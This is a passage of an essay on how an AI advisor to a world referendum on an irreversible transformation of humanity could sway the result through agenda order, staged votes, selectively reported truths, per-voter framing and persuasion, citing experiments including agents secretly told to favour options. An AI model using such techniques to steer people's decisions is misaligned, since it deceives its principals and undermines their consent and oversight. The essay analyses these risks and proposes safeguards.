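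The three blocs can illustrate this last possibility. Suppose a version of the full change, F*, is identical to F except that everyone is needlessly ill for a year. All three blocs rank F* immediately below F.

1. P meets F and wins.
2. S meets P and wins.
3. F* meets S and wins, because the gradual and all-or-nothing blocs would accept a year of illness to avoid S.

The public has chosen F*, although everyone prefers F. It rejected F in the first vote and never voted directly between the two. This outcome requires people to vote for what they prefer at each stage without thinking ahead.

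Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, find that an agenda setter's power is more limited in practice. It is much easier to lead a series of votes towards the centre of voters' preferences than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. An advisor that wanted an extreme result might need a long series of strange-looking votes, which could make the public suspicious. But several very different options may lie near the centre, and a choice between them could still be permanent.

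A real case comes from a large flying club to which Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged. The club had to choose which aircraft to buy. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) recounts that discussion had narrowed the possible fleets to a few hundred, members disagreed strongly, and the club would meet only once and decide by majority vote. Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, adds that only one member knew the agenda was designed to lead the club to that member's favorite fleet. The club followed the agenda and chose that fleet.

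The club might have chosen it anyway, so Plott and Levine tested the agenda's effect in the laboratory. They paid each participant an amount that depended on which of several lettered options the group chose, which gave participants preferences much like those club members had reported in a questionnaire. When the experimenters changed the agenda but not the payments, the groups' decisions changed. Plott still thinks nobody can know for certain whether the agenda determined the club's vote. Inferring that it did requires assuming that members' preferences were close to those in the laboratory and that members voted on them in the same way.

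These groups were small, and none of them was choosing anything permanent. But discussion does not seem to remove the effect. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) encouraged participants in an experiment to talk to each other, and the agenda remained a predominant influence on the result. People may also do little to resist it. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, found that committee chairs arranged the order of votes to suit themselves and that members punished them only weakly, partly because chairs were more likely than others to return support. The advisor's public would have even less reason to resist, since it believes the advisor means well.

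### Approval in small steps

The advisor could also divide the full change into stages and ask for approval of each one. Suppose there are three stages, each helping two blocs a little and harming the third a lot.

| Stage | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | -3 |
| 2 | +1 | -3 | +1 |
| 3 | -3 | +1 | +1 |
| All three | -1 | -1 | -1 |

Each stage passes by two to one, and at the end everyone is worse off. If the advisor had asked about all three stages together, everyone would have voted no. Foresight does not solve this problem, because even if bloc A knows it will lose at stage 3, voting against stage 1 would give up a gain without preventing the later loss. The blocs need a vote on the whole plan, or an agreement to reject every stage. If the stages are reversible, the blocs can also unanimously undo them afterwards.

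A single person with fixed standards could not end up worse off this way, because if she correctly judges each stage to be better than the one before, she must also prefer the end to the beginning. But her standards may change. She may get used to each stage and judge the next one against it, as the starlings did with their food pellets, or the change itself may alter what she values. An advisor could also compare each stage with the last, so that no stage seemed strange, even though the final result would have horrified her at the start.

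Proceeding in stages lets people learn from a partial version first, and it is not manipulative in itself. The important questions are whether voters knew where the stages might lead when they approved the first one, and whether they could still stop before the last reversible stage. An advisor that already has the final stage in mind should describe it before the first vote.

### Choosing which truths to report

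An advisor with no control over the agenda can still influence the result of a vote through what it chooses to investigate and report. This is true even if the public votes only once, on whether to make the full change or stay as it is, and everyone knows the rules. Economists call the study of such choices *information design*. Its best-known model is *Bayesian persuasion*, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, summarise it in three steps. The sender and the receiver start with the same beliefs. Before it learns the truth, the sender commits to a rule for what it will report. The receiver, who knows the rule, hears the report, updates her beliefs correctly and chooses what is best for her.

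Suppose the full change has ten equally likely outcomes, three good and seven bad. The public approves if the chance of a good outcome is at least 50 percent. At present that chance is 30 percent, so the public would vote no.

The advisor now promises to find out whether people's minds would remain stable for the first ten years, and to report the answer truthfully. Minds would remain stable in all three good cases, but also in three of the bad ones, where things go wrong later. If the answer is yes, three of the six remaining cases are good, so the chance of a good outcome is 50 percent and the public approves. If the answer is no, only bad cases remain and the public refuses. The answer will be yes in six cases out of ten, so the advisor has raised the probability of approval from zero to 60 percent by telling the truth.

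The same result follows from a short calculation. Let the report always be favourable if the change is good, and favourable with probability *x* if it is bad. A favourable report then has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7*x*. When voters hear one, the probability that the change is good is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

This is at least 0.5 if *x* is at most 3/7. At that limit, the probability of approval is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. No other rule can achieve a higher probability, because good cases must make up at least half of all approvals and only three cases in ten are good.

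The voters in this example are perfectly rational. They have no status quo bias and do not respond to framing or order. They know which question the advisor chose, may know why, and calculate the probabilities correctly. But they gain nothing from the report if a good change counts as +1, a bad one as -1 and staying the same as 0.

| What the advisor reports | Probability of approval | Probability of approving a bad change | Average result for the public |
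|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Whether the change would be good | 30% | 0% | +0.3 |
| Whether minds would stay stable for ten years | 60% | 30% | 0 |

With the question about stable minds, the public does no better on average than if the advisor had said nothing, because the three bad cases cancel all of the benefit from the three good ones.

A well-meaning advisor that agreed with the public about which outcomes are bad would have no reason to ask this question. It would do better by both their standards to report whether the change would be good, which takes no longer to say. It would be tempted to ask only if it thought that some outcomes the public considers bad were good, perhaps because it cares less than people do about staying recognisably human. Good intentions therefore prevent this kind of persuasion only when the advisor and the public agree on what a good outcome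 is.

### Informing a divided public

Voters may also disagree about how much risk to accept. Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara later extended the model to elections in which a politician designs the evidence that everyone sees. They showed that the politician's influence can leave most voters worse off under majority rule, and that most voters may therefore prefer to require a larger majority, which can force the politician to provide better evidence.

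The earlier calculation shows why. If the deciding voter approves once the probability that the change is good reaches *t*, and *t* is above 30 percent, the highest possible probability of approval is 0.3/*t*. Suppose the deciding voter needs 50 percent under simple majority rule, but is more cautious under a two-thirds rule and needs 75 percent. The highest probability of approval then falls from 60 percent to 40 percent, and the share of approved changes that are good rises from 50 percent to 75 percent. A high voting threshold therefore protects the status quo and also makes the advisor's report more informative.

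Different reports can also win over different majorities. The three stages in the table of small steps could instead be three equally likely results of a single change, each of which harms a different bloc. If nobody knows which result would occur, each bloc expects an average of -1/3 and votes no. If the advisor reveals the result, the two blocs that would benefit always vote yes. Full disclosure therefore turns certain rejection into certain approval, even though every bloc would have expected to lose from the change before the announcement. The voting rule is largely at fault, because it lets two-thirds of the public impose a large loss on the rest. But an advisor that knew this could get approval by telling everyone the whole truth, without tailoring its message to anyone.

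### What happens without commitment, or with a rival

The 60 percent result depends on the advisor committing to its question before it knows the answer. This assumption is plausible if the advisor is designing a trial whose result it can't predict, but less so if it already knows how the full change would turn out, because it can then choose what to report based on that knowledge.

Alert voters would reason that if the change were good, a truthful advisor that wanted approval would say so. If it says only that minds would stay stable for ten years, they can infer that the change is a bad one. The probability of approval then falls to 30 percent, as if the advisor had promised to tell them everything that mattered. But this inference depends on voters knowing what the advisor knows and what else it could have said, which is a lot to expect when it knows far more than they do.

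Voters who take each fact at face value would be worse off than before. Suppose stable minds, healthy bodies and peaceful societies would each occur in all three good cases. Stable minds would also occur in three of the bad cases, healthy bodies in two others and peaceful societies in the remaining two. In every case, the advisor could truthfully report at least one of these facts. Any one of them alone would raise the apparent chance of a good outcome to at least 50 percent, so these voters would always approve. They forget that the advisor chose which fact to tell them. A public commitment to report on particular questions, made before the answers are known, would protect them from this, but they would still need to check that the questions were good ones.

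The model also assumes that voters have no other source of information. If an independent investigator could always discover the truth and publish it, the advisor's choice of question would no longer matter. Less reliable critics may make little difference. Suppose they discover and expose half of all bad changes before the vote, and the advisor knows this in advance. It can choose an easier question, one with a favourable answer in six of the seven bad cases. The critics would expose three of those six on average, so the probability of approval would again be 60 percent. It would fall below that only if they caught more than four in seven bad changes. In the referendum example they would probably catch far fewer, because their facts also come from the advisor.

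Freeing voters from every bias would thus weaken the effects of order and wording, but the advisor could still determine the result by setting the agenda or selecting the evidence. Giving the decision to AI systems that act for the voters would not necessarily help, because they would face the same agenda and evidence. Frey and Ethayarajh cite recent experiments suggesting that such systems are even more susceptible than people to choice architecture designed for people.

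## Adapting the advice to each listener

An advisor that talks with voters can choose a different frame, order and emphasis for each of them, and change all three as they reply, whereas a printed voting guide gives everyone the same words in the same order. The advisor can therefore give two people different accounts of the same choice while telling both of them only true things. Suppose a woman mentions that her mother had dementia. The advisor can start with what the full change would do for ageing minds. If the first-year risk of catastrophe alarms her, it can add the comparison over a century, which sounds milder. If her neighbour worries about his grandchildren's freedom, it can tell him about the reversible option first.

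The legal scholar Karen Yeung gave this worry its best-known form in 2017, before chatbots could hold such a conversation. She used the word *hypernudge* for a nudge that software builds from data about people and keeps updating. Unlike a cafeteria layout, which is the same for every customer, a hypernudge changes as the person's behaviour changes, sends data about that behaviour back to whoever runs the system, and draws on patterns across the whole population. Yeung had search results and news feeds in mind, but a system can also respond to signals people do not know they are giving. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), for example, describes an experiment in which 24 people argued with a chatbot that adapted to their heart rate and pupil size, at first without their knowledge.

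Koralus fears that AI advice could become an "autocomplete for life", but also offers some reassurance. Researchers have struggled to find frames that reliably shift choices, and for many decisions a large number of equivalent frames probably give about the same result on average. But these averages matter less if the advisor can choose a different frame for each voter. Suppose voters choose between the full change and the status quo, and the advisor has two fair descriptions of the change, A and B. Thirty percent of voters approve under either description and 40 percent refuse under either. Another 15 percent approve only if they read A, and the last 15 percent only if they read B.

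| Who reads what | Approval |
|---|---|
| Everyone reads A | 45% |
| Everyone reads B | 45% |
| Each voter reads the description more likely to win her approval | 60% |
| Each voter reads the description less likely to win her approval | 30% |

An experiment comparing A with B would show no framing effect, yet matching descriptions to voters can move the result by 30 points. To match them, the advisor must know who responds to which description. If it guesses correctly for a share *a* of the voters who could go either way, approval is 30 + 30*a* percent, so a majority approves if *a* is above two-thirds.

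### How well AI predicts individual choices

Pilli and Nallur tested whether language models could predict what each participant in their chatbot experiments had chosen. They gave the models the person's age, sex and other background details and, in some runs, the transcript of the conversation before the question. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, adding the transcript raised accuracy from 47 to 63 percent on a question about driving or taking public transport, and from 62 to 76 percent on one about investments. It made little difference on the other four questions.

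The improvement may have had little to do with the individual. When Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies with random text, accuracy barely changed, so the models seem to have relied more on the structure of the conversation than on what the person wrote. Predicting a choice is also easier than predicting how a different description would have changed it. A voter can see the question for the first time under only one description, so the advisor would have to infer the difference from people who resemble her.

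Greater general ability does not automatically help either. GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at reproducing the biases that Pilli and Nallur found in people. Both models are now well behind the best, and the advisor is assumed to be an excellent predictor. But these results do not show that current systems can already do the matching in the example above.

### Conversations meant to persuade

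Current systems are much better at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of the studies, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human, depending on the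 group of persuaders.

Both the AI and the debaters could adapt to the listener, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tailoring. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it said. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, similarly attributes AI's political influence to large volumes of plausible information more than to psychological profiling.

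Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. A truthful advisor would make only accurate claims, but it has a practically endless supply of them. How much it tells each voter may therefore matter more than which frame it picks for her.

An AI may change people's minds without trying to. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this with chatbots that discussed conspiracy theories. A chatbot that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one instructed to change people's minds. A chatbot told to persuade without evidence did much worse. An advisor that recommends nothing could therefore have as much effect as one that campaigns. This may not hold for the full change, however. Most conspiracy theories are false, so the facts count against them, but voters who knew the facts about the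 full change would still have to decide what they value.

The effect is far smaller when persuasion is hidden in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that, over eight weeks, covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

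### Advice with and without a side

The advisor in the referendum is supposed to inform people, so experiments on ordinary advice are a closer comparison. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 areas such as investing, sharing money and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI before choosing. The AI gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The choices of people with opposite leanings still moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected the AI to push them further apart.

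Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI still raised enough neglected considerations to outweigh its flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, people who talked with the AI were somewhat more accurate. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI more flattering, it brought people together less, but it still left them no further apart than people who had no chat.

In another experiment, advice had no detectable effect on charitable giving. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. People gave an average of £25.80 after discussing it with an AI, £28.30 after discussing it with another participant, and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect of several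 pounds.

When the researchers put the decision to the same AI directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested about £37 on average, nearly the same as human advisors did. Maier and colleagues conclude that the AI had accommodated the user's point of view. Adapting to the listener may have made the AI less influential here, because it brought the advice closer to what the person already wanted.

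The news agency Mediafax describes an experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate a fictional programme for farms with the help of an AI agent. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers secretly told each agent which option to favour, chosen at random, but required it to represent the data honestly and to change its position if the evidence went against it. Analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. When they had already stated a different preference, they switched in 60 percent of cases.

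About half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought their final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Most had repeated arguments the agent had given them, but only 15 percent said where the arguments came from. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the referendum, because the agent was truthful and neither option was a mistake. But it had only one task and few participants, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents strong leanings. The agents also helped carry out the analysis, so some analysts may have gone along with them for convenience.

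### Why the results differ

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The first step probably explains much of the gap between 1 point and 21. The covert chatbot could argue only when the user happened to raise the policy, while the open conversation was entirely about it. Openness itself is unlikely to have caused the gap, because *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive.

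AI can change what people do with their money as well as what they say, although the malaria experiment might suggest otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Less money was at stake than the £97 in the malaria experiment, but the AI's goal may be the more important difference. It had instructions to raise donations, while the AI in the malaria experiment had instructions only to discuss the decision. The Anthropic agents also had a side to argue for, and people followed them.

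These experiments also paid people to take part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts the strong results in studies with a lack of evidence that AI is persuading people on that scale outside them. Velez and colleagues likewise think that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. That is a good reason to doubt the danger in election campaigns, but it applies less to the referendum, where voters would start the conversation themselves to learn about the options. If the advisor favoured one option, even the covert effect of 1 point could decide a close vote.

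### What they suggest about a stronger advisor

The advisor could presumably persuade people at least as well as current systems, if it tried. How much better it could do depends on why those systems work. If people respond mainly to the number of claims, the advisor is also limited by how fast they can read. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so ten times as many claims would not have ten times the effect. But if the right three facts can persuade a particular voter more than thirty other facts would, predicting people better could make the advisor much more persuasive. Nobody has tested this with an AI that predicts people as well as the advisor would.

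The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation study, they detected no effect on a new donation. This is reassuring for an ordinary policy, but a permanent decision only requires enough people to approve on one day. A long gap between the last conversation and the vote would give temporary effects time to fade, but voters would also forget some of what they had learned, and many would probably want to ask the advisor again.

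People may also hold their views about human nature more firmly than their views about a British policy. But the AI's advantage over humans was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue, and no voter would know much about the full change.

### One text for everyone or one for each voter

Making the advisor give everyone the same text is an obvious safeguard against this kind of influence, but people do not all understand the same text equally well. Suppose 60 percent of voters read tables of probabilities easily, and the other 40 percent struggle with them. Once they understand the full change, 45 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second would favour it. If the common text is full of tables, only half of the second group follows it, and the rest vote for the status quo to be safe. Approval is then 27 + 14 = 41 percent. If the advisor instead explains the same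 facts to the second group in a way they can all follow, approval is 27 + 28 = 55 percent. The common text would therefore reverse the result, mostly to the disadvantage of people who read tables badly.

Conversation can also address a misunderstanding that nobody foresaw when writing a printed guide. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a chatbot that first asks people what they believe and why, then gives evidence that bears on those reasons and admits when there is too little information to settle a point. A voter with an unusual worry about the full change would probably learn more from such a conversation than from another general leaflet.

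Separate conversations do not necessarily divide the public. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study moved closer together even though the AI gave them arguments that favoured their own leanings. But agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than it looks. The Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA, in *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями*, reports a related concern from the Anthropic experiment, that research teams using models with the same leanings may seem to reach independent conclusions when they do not. Several billion people who have each talked with the advisor could likewise agree because of its leanings. A single text given to everyone has this weakness too, because any slant in it pushes all readers in the same direction.

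The example with two descriptions shows the case against tailoring most clearly. Suppose A calls the full change an enhancement that everyone survives, and B calls it the creation of successors who keep people's memories. Sixty percent of voters approve when the advisor matches descriptions to them, but 55 percent would refuse if everyone heard only A, and 55 percent would refuse if everyone heard only B. Adding up the tailored votes hides both majorities and combines approval of surviving with approval of being succeeded, so it is hard to say what the public has agreed to.

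Voters in ordinary elections also read different newspapers and meet different canvassers, and hardly anyone concludes that their votes cannot be added up. A defender of tailoring can point to this, and the comparison seems partly right. If the advisor gave A or B to each voter at random, approval in the example would be 45 percent, the same as if everyone had read either one. Variety alone therefore does not create a false majority. The extra 15 points appear only when somebody chooses each voter's description according to how she will vote after reading it. Newspapers and campaigns try to do this too, but they compete, and none of them controls what everyone hears. The advisor could choose every voter's description to influence total approval.

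This suggests that the advisor should adapt its explanations to what people understand and never to how they will vote, the same rule proposed earlier for presentation in general. Voters would find it hard to tell whether the advisor was following this rule. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A voter can inspect every reason in description A, but she can't see from the text that she received it because she would have refused if shown B. Her impression of the advisor wouldn't help much either, because people in the malaria experiment who thought their advisor agreed with them tended to find it less manipulative, whether it was an AI or a human.

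The organisers could test the rule by giving a random sample of voters explanations that the advisor had written for other people. If these voters understand less, the tailoring was helping people to understand. If they understand just as much but vote differently, the tailoring was probably steering people's votes. If both change, the result is ambiguous, because better understanding is a good reason to vote differently. The test would leave some people with a worse explanation before a permanent decision, so the organisers should keep the sample small and run the test early enough to correct any confusion before the real vote.

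A compromise is to give everyone the same short statement of the options, the main risks and the rules of the vote, and let the advisor explain it to each person in the way they need. Koralus proposes that AI ask people questions that help them inquire for themselves instead of guiding them to an answer. That could reduce the advisor's influence, though the order of its questions would still affect which reasons come to mind first. The advisor could also publish its answers to common questions, as a judge who gets a question from one juror normally answers in front of the whole jury.

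The common statement does not remove the dilemma, because private explanations could still slant how people read it. But voters could compare what the advisor had told them with a text they all shared. Later generations, who would have to live with the result, could also read what the public had agreed to, which would be hard to reconstruct from several billion separate conversations.

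## Whether consent given under a frame is valid

A voter who reads the common statement and approves the full change might have refused if the statement had been worded differently. Medical ethicists have argued since 2011 about how much this matters. Their usual example is a patient who agrees to an operation when her doctor says that 90 percent of patients survive it, but would have refused if the doctor had said that 10 percent die. She is competent, she has the relevant numbers, and nobody has lied to her or threatened her.

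### A patient who would have refused

Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, starts from the idea that consent waives a right. A patient who agrees to surgery gives up her right not to be cut open. If she agrees under one description of the operation but would refuse under another that is just as informative, her agreement suggests that she has waived the right, and her disposition to refuse suggests that she has kept it. She cannot have done both, so Hanna concludes that the patient's consent is irrelevant to whether the doctor may operate.

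Hanna objects to the reply that only the patient's actual "yes" counts, because whether surgery is permissible would then depend on "something as trivial as how the question is asked". Saying that she had enough information doesn't help either, because that considers only how much she knew and ignores everything else that affected her choice. He thinks that if no reply works, there may be good reason to reconsider whether consent waives rights at all. The doubt would extend far beyond this patient, since framing effects are common and every doctor must use some frame.

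Even if this argument shows that the referendum settles nothing, the advisor still needs the public's approval to do what is best. People keep their rights until they give them up, so a surgeon who learns that a patient's consent was invalid has lost his permission to operate. If it is unclear whether she consented, he should ask her again before he operates.

Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, denies that consent is invalid merely because the person would have refused under an equivalent frame. The disposition to refuse may still be a sign that something else is wrong. Hanna holds that a person's consent is insufficiently informed if he would refuse under a more informative description. That refusal would reveal a gap in what he knew. But "10 percent die" is no more informative than "90 percent survive", so if a patient consents under the second description but would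 refuse under the first, his refusal would not reveal such a gap.

If a patient who consented would have refused under negative wording, this could reveal a gap in understanding. Gelinas considers whether negative wording regularly causes small misunderstandings. If the doctor knew that it did, negative wording alone might not adequately describe the operation, and it would matter less that the patient would have refused after hearing it. William Simkulet similarly suggests that framing can help patients understand their options, in which case doctors might be required to use it. *Physicians' framing and recommendations. Are they nudging?* (2018) replies that framing can also violate the requirements of informed consent.

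If Gelinas is right, an advisor that finds voters reversing their choices should look for the cause. Some may have misread a percentage and need a better explanation. Others may understand both wordings but have no settled preference, like Sartre's student, and may be able to give valid consent to whatever they choose.

Even if every individual vote is valid, the result may not express the public's own judgement, because the wording could tip a few percent of voters and so decide the matter for everyone.

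### Framing someone towards her own good

Shlomo Cohen argues in *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013) that in many cases nudging lets a doctor do what is best for a patient while respecting her autonomy, though he concedes that it can also improperly exploit people's cognitive weaknesses.

Chwang discusses several of Cohen's arguments. In one, Cohen borrows the philosopher Onora O'Neill's idea that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception, and argues that a doctor who accurately reports that 90 percent survive does neither. In another, he gives autonomy priority over the patient's interests, but interprets autonomy in whatever way best fits those interests. He also points out that the patient actually prefers the operation, while her preference against it is only hypothetical.

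Chwang replies that the last two arguments would also excuse leaving patients ignorant. A patient who knows nothing of the risks may actually prefer surgery too, and her ignorance may lead her to the treatment that is best for her. The argument from O'Neill assumes without proof that only coercion and deception can invalidate consent. Someone who gets a drunk person to agree to sex by taking advantage of her agreeable mood need not coerce or deceive her, but her consent is still invalid. Blumenthal-Barby (2013) makes a similar criticism in *On Nudging and Informed Consent*.

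Cohen's position still looks attractive in one kind of case. Suppose a patient wants above all to live, surgery is her best chance, and she would refuse it only because the word "die" frightened her. The doctor has to use some wording, and he seems to respect her more by choosing the wording that leads her to what she wants. But this defence depends on the doctor knowing her goal before he asks. The referendum is meant to reveal the public's goal, so an advisor that worded the question to win approval could not use the same defence.

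In *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, Samuel Director reaches a conclusion close to Cohen's. He argues that people constantly consent for trivial reasons. A diner might order the salad because the waiter mentioned it, and would have ordered steak if the waiter had mentioned that instead, but it would be absurd for the waiter to refuse to bring the salad. Similarly, a furniture seller may say that 90 percent of his couches last over five years because he knows this sells more couches than saying that 10 percent don't, and the buyer's consent is still valid. Director thinks calling such choices invalid is paternalistic, because competent adults are entitled to make irrational decisions.

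The comparison with the waiter is not quite fair, because mentioning the steak would have given the diner new information. But the argument from paternalism is strong, especially for refusals. If framing invalidated choices, it would also invalidate the refusal of a patient who had heard that 10 percent of patients die, and the doctor still should not be allowed to operate on her. Doubting an approval is less intrusive, because the doctor only has to ask again. Asking again would be unnecessary for a salad order but reasonable before an operation, and more so before a permanent change to everyone.

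Director also distinguishes influence within a conversation, which he thinks is too weak to undermine autonomy, from "global" manipulation, which he accepts may undermine it. In global manipulation, someone controls a person's whole environment, as a cult might. The advisor falls somewhere between the two. Each of its sentences is a conversational influence, and it does not reprogram anyone's values, but it supplies nearly everything voters know about the options. A defence of furniture sellers does not clearly extend to the advisor, because their customers can also read reviews and visit other shops.

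### Framing as a kind of ignorance

Chwang agrees with Director about furniture, and borrows an example from Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer in which someone buys a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists are badly injured. She would not have bought it if she had known, but the sale is still valid. It is also valid if the seller says that 90 percent of riders are satisfied, and she would not have bought it if told that 10 percent are dissatisfied. But her consent to surgery might be invalid if the doctor failed to mention a serious risk.

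Chwang infers that where ignorance invalidates consent, framing effects do too, because a patient who cannot reason consistently about the facts is less able to choose autonomously, just like one who lacks them. Medicine has moved from requiring consent to requiring informed consent, and he thinks it should now also require that consent be free of framing effects. His argument depends on framing effects being irrational, which *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* disputes.

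Chwang tentatively offers two reasons why medicine has stricter standards than bicycle shops. Medical decisions usually have higher stakes, so it matters more that they are autonomous. Doctors also know much more than patients, and only doctors can reasonably be expected to master such a complicated and fast-changing subject, so explaining the risks burdens doctors much less than it benefits patients. Few doctors are experts on framing, but Chwang thinks that someone on the medical team should be, just as someone must be able to explain the risks of an MRI scan even if the technician cannot.

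Director objects that high stakes and unequal knowledge are not special to medicine. Buying a house has high stakes, and car sellers know far more than their customers, yet framing does not seem to invalidate these sales. The examples show that high stakes or unequal knowledge may not be enough to invalidate consent given under a frame. But a house buyer can hire a surveyor, compare banks and eventually sell the house. Voters in the referendum have no independent expert to consult, and they cannot reverse the transformation.

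Both of Chwang's reasons therefore apply more strongly to the advisor than to any doctor. The advisor would probably also know how framing affects choices, whereas a doctor may honestly say she had no idea that "survive" would persuade more patients than "die".

Someone who agrees with Cohen could argue that if refusing the change would be disastrous, the advisor has even more reason to get people to approve it. Chwang, by contrast, holds that high stakes make it more important to respect an autonomous decision, even when it leads to a terrible outcome, though he does not try to explain why. His view is harder to accept in a referendum, where the outcome also affects people who voted against the change.

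### Three remedies that fail

One possible remedy is to go ahead if the patient would still consent were she immune to framing. Chwang objects that this is hard to find out. More fundamentally, patients are owed a real choice. Except perhaps in an emergency, a surgeon who conceals a risk cannot excuse himself by saying that the patient would have agreed anyway.

The advisor could overcome the practical objection if it were good enough at predicting what unbiased voters would choose. But if it acted on its prediction, it would replace the vote with a forecast that nobody else could check. If there is time to organise a world referendum, it could not appeal to the exception for emergencies either.

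Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp favour another remedy, which is to present the information in every relevant frame. Chwang imagines a naturally pessimistic patient who becomes more hopeful than she would like whenever she hears the word "survival". Giving her both the survival and mortality figures would not reveal what she really wants. Other patients may fix on whichever figure comes first, so the order would act as a new frame.

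A doctor could also look for a neutral frame, such as a pie chart with 90 percent of the circle marked as survival. Chwang cites some evidence that pie charts can eliminate the usual framing effect. But a patient who pays more attention to red than to blue might change her answer if the chart's colours were swapped. Even if the chart suggests neither a gain nor a loss, it may not reveal what people want. Two patients might both refuse after hearing the mortality rate and both accept after seeing the chart, although only one of them really wants the operation. Likewise, a very plain ballot might be fairer than a stirring one, but its result would not necessarily be what the public really wanted.

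### Debiasing and the regress

Chwang proposes to *debias* patients, which means removing the framing effect so that they give the same answer under every frame. This resembles the first remedy but differs in an important way. The claim that a patient would consent if she were immune to framing describes a person she may not be, whereas the claim that she consents, and would also have consented under any other frame, describes her as she is. If the second claim is true, framing does not affect whether she consents.

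Chwang first imagines a hat that makes its wearer recognise equivalent descriptions and treat them alike. More practically, he suggests that a doctor could explain framing effects at length, or ask patients to think like scientists. In one study he cites, the framing effect disappeared when a questionnaire asked people to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment and the information most important to their choice. Director doubts that debiasing will work, and quotes Blumenthal-Barby's later judgement that there is little evidence that teaching people about biases removes them. The study is compatible with that judgement, because the questionnaire made people think about their treatment and did not teach them about bias.

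Some patients may still reverse their choices when the frame changes, even after a thorough explanation. Chwang compares them with research volunteers who still believe that a trial will benefit them after the researchers have told them it won't. If the purpose of consent is to secure fully rational decisions, these people are not competent to consent. If its purpose is to give people a reasonable chance to say no, an honest effort to explain is enough. Chwang does not choose between these views, and both are awkward in a referendum. The first would disqualify every voter whose choice still depended on the frame, which amounts to a competence test for voting. The second would validate whatever result the wording produced, as long as the advisor had made an honest effort to explain.

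Different debiasing methods may also produce different answers. In an example Chwang discusses, a patient consents under every frame if told to think like a scientist, but refuses under every frame if told to think like an insurance agent, perhaps because insurance makes her think about risk. Neither answer is a framing effect. Chwang replies that there is no evidence that this happens, and that the doctor could tell her about this bias too. But that explanation might introduce another bias, which would need its own explanation, and so on indefinitely.

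Brooks (2013), in *Should we nudge informed consent?*, argues that since nudging is inevitable, doctors should ask only how best to do it. Chwang thinks this kind of objection goes too far. Patients can't learn everything about their drugs either, but nobody concludes from this that informed consent is impossible. Doctors explain what matters most and simplify the rest. They could likewise remove the most important framing effects they can reasonably be expected to know about.

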